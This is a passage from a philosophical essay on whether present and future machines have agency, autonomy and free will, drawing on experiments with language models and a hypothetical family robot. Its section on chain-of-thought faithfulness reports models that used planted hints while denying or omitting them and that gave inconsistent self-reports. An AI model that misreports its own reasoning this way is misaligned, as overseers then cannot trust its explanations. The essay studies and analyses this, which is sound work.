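Even with time to reason, the largest model contradicted itself on about four curves in ten. But the test is strict, because a curve passes only if none of the six steps up a ladder causes a fall. If each step had an independent 92 per cent chance of causing no fall, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass. Another model, GPT-5.5, also helped judge which rungs were better, so a model with unusual but consistent values might look incoherent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers overstated their case when they reported that coherent values emerge as models grow. In these results, reasoning before answering made more difference than model size.

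People's preferences also change with wording, sometimes greatly, so having desires can't require perfectly stable preferences. But if a person's choices reversed this often, we would doubt whether she had settled what she wanted, and the same doubt seems fair here.

### Whether the reasons models give are the ones that moved them

If a courier says she took the canal path because it was shorter, a sceptic can lengthen the path and see whether she still takes it. Researchers have run similar checks on chain of thought, the text in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A even when it was wrong, and they justified it on other grounds. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes models doing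 the same when they agree with a user's mistaken belief and then produce a plausible argument for it.

Later experimenters tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. They asked the same question with and without a hint, such as a note naming an answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had caused the switch, and an honest account of the model's reasoning would mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that such models admitted relying on a hint in less than 20 per cent of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using one to answer it. Models' descriptions of their own states have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) presented situations in different terms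 while keeping the model's functional state fixed, and the model's reports about its state changed with the wording.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, though that research tested only hints about what the user believed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model explained its answer, and a second model predicted the first one's behaviour better with the explanation than without it. When the experimenters increased the amount of reasoning over four levels, the explanations became slightly more helpful for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no more helpful for GPT-5.2.

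These findings can all be true, because an explanation may describe how a model usually decides and still leave out an odd influence that an experimenter has planted. People also miss such influences. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers cited the quality of the stockings, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected them. Missing a hidden influence therefore isn't enough to show that a model doesn't act for reasons. But a hint printed in the question is hardly hidden, and we would expect a person who relied on it to know that she had.

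Training partly explains the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that developers score a chain of thought by whether the final answer is right, which doesn't require the text to describe how the model reached that answer. Systems that put a network's internal states into words have the same problem, because developers score the words by how well another system can reconstruct the states from them. In both cases the text can score well without accurately describing anything, and it will still read fluently because the model learned from fluent human writing.

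### Bertolini's test

Bertolini proposed an adjusted Turing test for strong autonomy, which a robot passes if and only if it can develop rational explanations for its actions, "in this way showing intention". Language models have weakened this test and the similar ones that Moor and Sullins proposed, because a robot that uses a language model can explain almost anything it does, even when its actual reasons differ from the ones it gives.

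The hint experiments are counterexamples to the claim that every robot that can explain itself is strongly autonomous. A model that copies an answer from a note and then derives it from first principles has given a rational explanation, but this shows only that it can write one. Bertolini could require the explanation to be true. Testers could then plant an error in the model's reasoning and see whether its action changes, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* does with answers. If the action changes, the reasoning at least helped to cause it. The paper finds that how much answers depend on the reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task, so a robot might pass on hard decisions and fail on easy ones.

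Even a true explanation wouldn't show that a robot is strongly autonomous by Bertolini's own definition. Suppose the grocery robot says that it took the high street because the customer wanted milk by ten, and tests confirm that the deadline made the difference. The robot has explained its action rationally and correctly, but its goal is still the customer's. Bertolini also requires strongly autonomous actions to be undetermined, and the explanation doesn't show whether this one was.

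Strong autonomy also probably does not require the ability to explain oneself. A woman who loses her language after a stroke may still decide to leave her husband, pack a bag and go. If her private understanding of why she is leaving counts as an explanation, she meets the requirement, but observers then have nothing to check. Explanations remain useful mainly as a source of hypotheses, since testers can use a machine's explanation to choose which condition to change next.

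### Verdicts on the four machines

The criteria have both permissive and demanding readings, and disagreements about present machines often come down to which of these people have in mind.

| Criterion | Permissive reading | Which machines meet it | Demanding reading | Which machines meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding designers' intentions | does things its makers did not intend | all four | adopts an end for itself | none so far |
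| Non-determinism | too complex for engineers to model deterministically | car, household robot, software agent | makes an undetermined choice that it controls | unknown, as for people |
| Ethical choice | takes harm to people into account | software agent; car, in a narrow range | acts for the moral reason itself | none shown |
| Intention | goals and beliefs explain it well | car, household robot, software agent; vacuum doubtful | has stable beliefs and desires that fit together | unsettled; vacuum no |
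| Alternatives | compares possible actions | car, software agent; some household robots | could act otherwise given exactly the same past | unknown, as for people |
| Control | its action changes when its goal or map does | all four | responds to a wide range of reasons, including moral ones | none shown; software agent comes closest |
| Goals of its own | sets itself subgoals | car, software agent; some household robots | revises its final goals for reasons | none shown |
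| Moral understanding | applies moral concepts to new cases in words | software agent; household robot if it can converse | grasps why wrongs matter and acts accordingly | none shown |
| Consciousness | represents its own mental states and uses them | perhaps the beginnings, in the software agent | has experiences such as pain | little reason to think any does |

The permissive columns alone could support Martela's conclusion that some machines already have free will. The demanding columns don't straightforwardly support the opposite conclusion, because people do no better than machines in the entries on undetermined choice and the ability to act otherwise.

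The software agent often does better than the household robot, although it has no body, mostly because it can put a plan into words, compare it with others and change it. A household robot that turns images directly into movements may fold a shirt well without ever representing another way to fold it. The car constantly represents alternatives, but nearly all of them are paths along a road.

On consciousness, the table follows Chai and Railton, who distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A being with access consciousness represents its own mental states and uses them to guide thought and action. Phenomenal consciousness consists of experiences such as sights and pains. Chai and Railton think that systems that build models of themselves may have the beginnings of access consciousness. The unreliable self-reports described above suggest that present language models have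 only a rough model of themselves.

### The case that present systems lack genuine agency

Formosa and colleagues would object even to some of the permissive verdicts. Their argument has three premises:

1. Present AI systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and don't show true goal-directed behaviour in their environment.
2. They can't authentically shape how they engage with the world.
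3. They lack critical self-reflection and the other skills that autonomy requires.

They conclude that present systems lack both genuine agency and genuine autonomy.

A new system prompt switched most of the hedge-fund models from pursuing profit to pursuing low emissions, so their objectives were rigid only in the sense that someone else chose them. But the basic agent that Formosa and colleagues use as a contrast is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting its movements to survive and didn't choose its goal either. If flexibly pursuing an unchosen goal is enough for the bacterium, it should be enough for a software agent. List would agree, because on his account an agent needs goals that help explain its behaviour, whoever supplied them.

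Formosa and colleagues have a better reply than the one about programming, namely that the bacterium dies if it fails, whereas the software agent has nothing to lose when the fund does badly. Anyone who accepts this biological account of goals has a principled reason to deny that present machines are agents at all. Formosa and colleagues also argue that language models can't learn from experience as it happens, but this is no longer true of every system. Chai and Railton describe methods that let agents adapt their reasoning while they work.

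The premise about engaging authentically with the world rests partly on a story by the philosopher Joseph Raz. A man in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, and his options are too limited for him to direct his own life. The vacuum cleaner is similarly limited, but a software agent with a web browser and a company's money has more options than it could ever consider. If the agent lacks autonomy, it must be because it has no values of its own to guide its choices. The ladder experiments support the idea that it has none, since a model that prefers the cleaner river and then reverses its choice doesn't seem to have a settled view. The stable preferences that Huang and Diggans found count somewhat against this, though a stable preference for one airline may only reflect the training data.

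Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people whose values come from oppressive socialisation, because training imposes a system's values from outside. The comparison doesn't support their claim about agency, because people who grow up under oppression are still agents, and some of them come to reject what they were taught. The important question is whether a machine could also come to reject the values it was trained to have.

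This is the subject of the remaining premise, which is the best supported. An agent needs some idea of what moves her to examine her values critically, and the hint experiments suggest that language models often have a poor idea of what moves them. Formosa and colleagues also note that a model can write "I respect myself" without having any self-respect. Still, none of the experiments gave a model both evidence against its values and the power to change them, so they can't establish that a model would be unable to revise its values. Reasoning models behaved more coherently than others on the ladders, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the new goal that the standard version ignored. This may be a modest form of reflection, although in the hedge-fund experiment it made the model better at following instructions.

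Formosa and colleagues make a strong case that present systems aren't autonomous in the sense that adult humans are. Their case that these systems lack basic agency is much weaker, unless they defend the view that an agent must have something at stake.

### A machine that engineers might build

Suppose a robot has lived with the same family for eight years. It can partly repair its own body, remembers all eight years, keeps learning, and can weaken or drop any of its aims, including those it came with. No such robot exists, but researchers are working on most of these abilities, including the open-ended learning that van Lier and colleagues describe. They expect serious difficulties in building such learning into general-purpose robots, because nobody can foresee what such a robot will learn in someone's home.

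When the robot arrives, one of its main aims is to keep the grandfather safe, so it stops him from gardening after he falls. Over several years it finds that he is miserable indoors. It gradually gives more weight to what he wants and eventually helps him down the steps to his tomatoes. The family's instructions haven't changed, and no engineer intended this change in the robot's priorities.

To learn whether the robot really revised its aim, testers could run copies of it through altered versions of the eight years. In one version, the grandfather would be happy indoors. If the robot had changed its aim because he was miserable, this copy should keep him there. In another, he would still be happy, but testers would insert records from a different robot that had neglected safety. A copy that then became careless would be drifting, as the hedge-fund models did when they inherited GPT-4o-mini's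 record. If the copies changed course when the grandfather was unhappy but not when they met a bad example, the robot would have revised its aim for a reason.

A robot that passed would meet several demanding readings in the table for the first time. It would have adopted an end, revised a final goal for a reason, and responded to at least one moral reason that no one had told it to consider. Its long memory could give it preferences that outlast any single task, and a history of forming its values using its own judgement, which Mele's account of autonomy requires. Having a body would matter mainly if the robot could lose something by neglecting it, and a machine that the company replaces overnight, including its memories, has less at stake than the bacterium.

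Even if a robot keeps its memories, it may be unclear whether it is still the same agent. Chai and Railton note that it is hard to say which AI agent is responsible for an outcome, because a car's software may run partly in the cloud and companies continually update or replace their systems. Suppose the robot promises the grandfather in March that it will never lock the garden door again. In June the company installs a new neural network but keeps the old memories. If the robot locks the door in July, it is unclear whether it has broken its own promise or is now a different agent from the one that made it. Engineers could avoid the problem by changing the network only gradually, but they couldn't determine from their measurements how much change would produce a different agent.

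No amount of engineering would settle several other questions. Compatibilists and incompatibilists would still disagree about whether a deterministic robot could choose freely, and adding a chip that generates random noise would only raise the luck objection. A successful test would not persuade those who think that no designed being can own its values, since their objection concerns the robot's origin rather than its abilities.

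Consciousness is different, because there is presumably a fact about whether the robot feels anything when the grandfather falls. Engineers could give the robot a better model of its own states, and so more access consciousness. But as Chai and Railton say, people understand very little about phenomenal consciousness, including its physical basis and what it contributes to thought. Without an accepted theory, an engineer who built a conscious robot could not reliably tell that she had succeeded. Better science might change that, but it would leave open the philosophical question of whether a moral agent has to be conscious.

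Formosa and colleagues think that a future machine without consciousness could perhaps be a moral agent in a limited sense, if it could identify what matters morally in complex situations, weigh competing principles, and decide well in many kinds of new case. The family's robot might qualify, but a toaster that deliberated about whether to warn people of its hot surface would not, because it could do so little else. Formosa and colleagues also hold that only a conscious being can be wronged, because only a conscious being can register a setback to its interests. The being needn't feel pleasure or pain. They imagine a "Vulcan" who feels neither but is still aware of being thwarted. On their view, if the robot isn't aware of anything, the grandfather could still rightly blame it for locking the garden door, but the family wouldn't wrong it by scrapping it.
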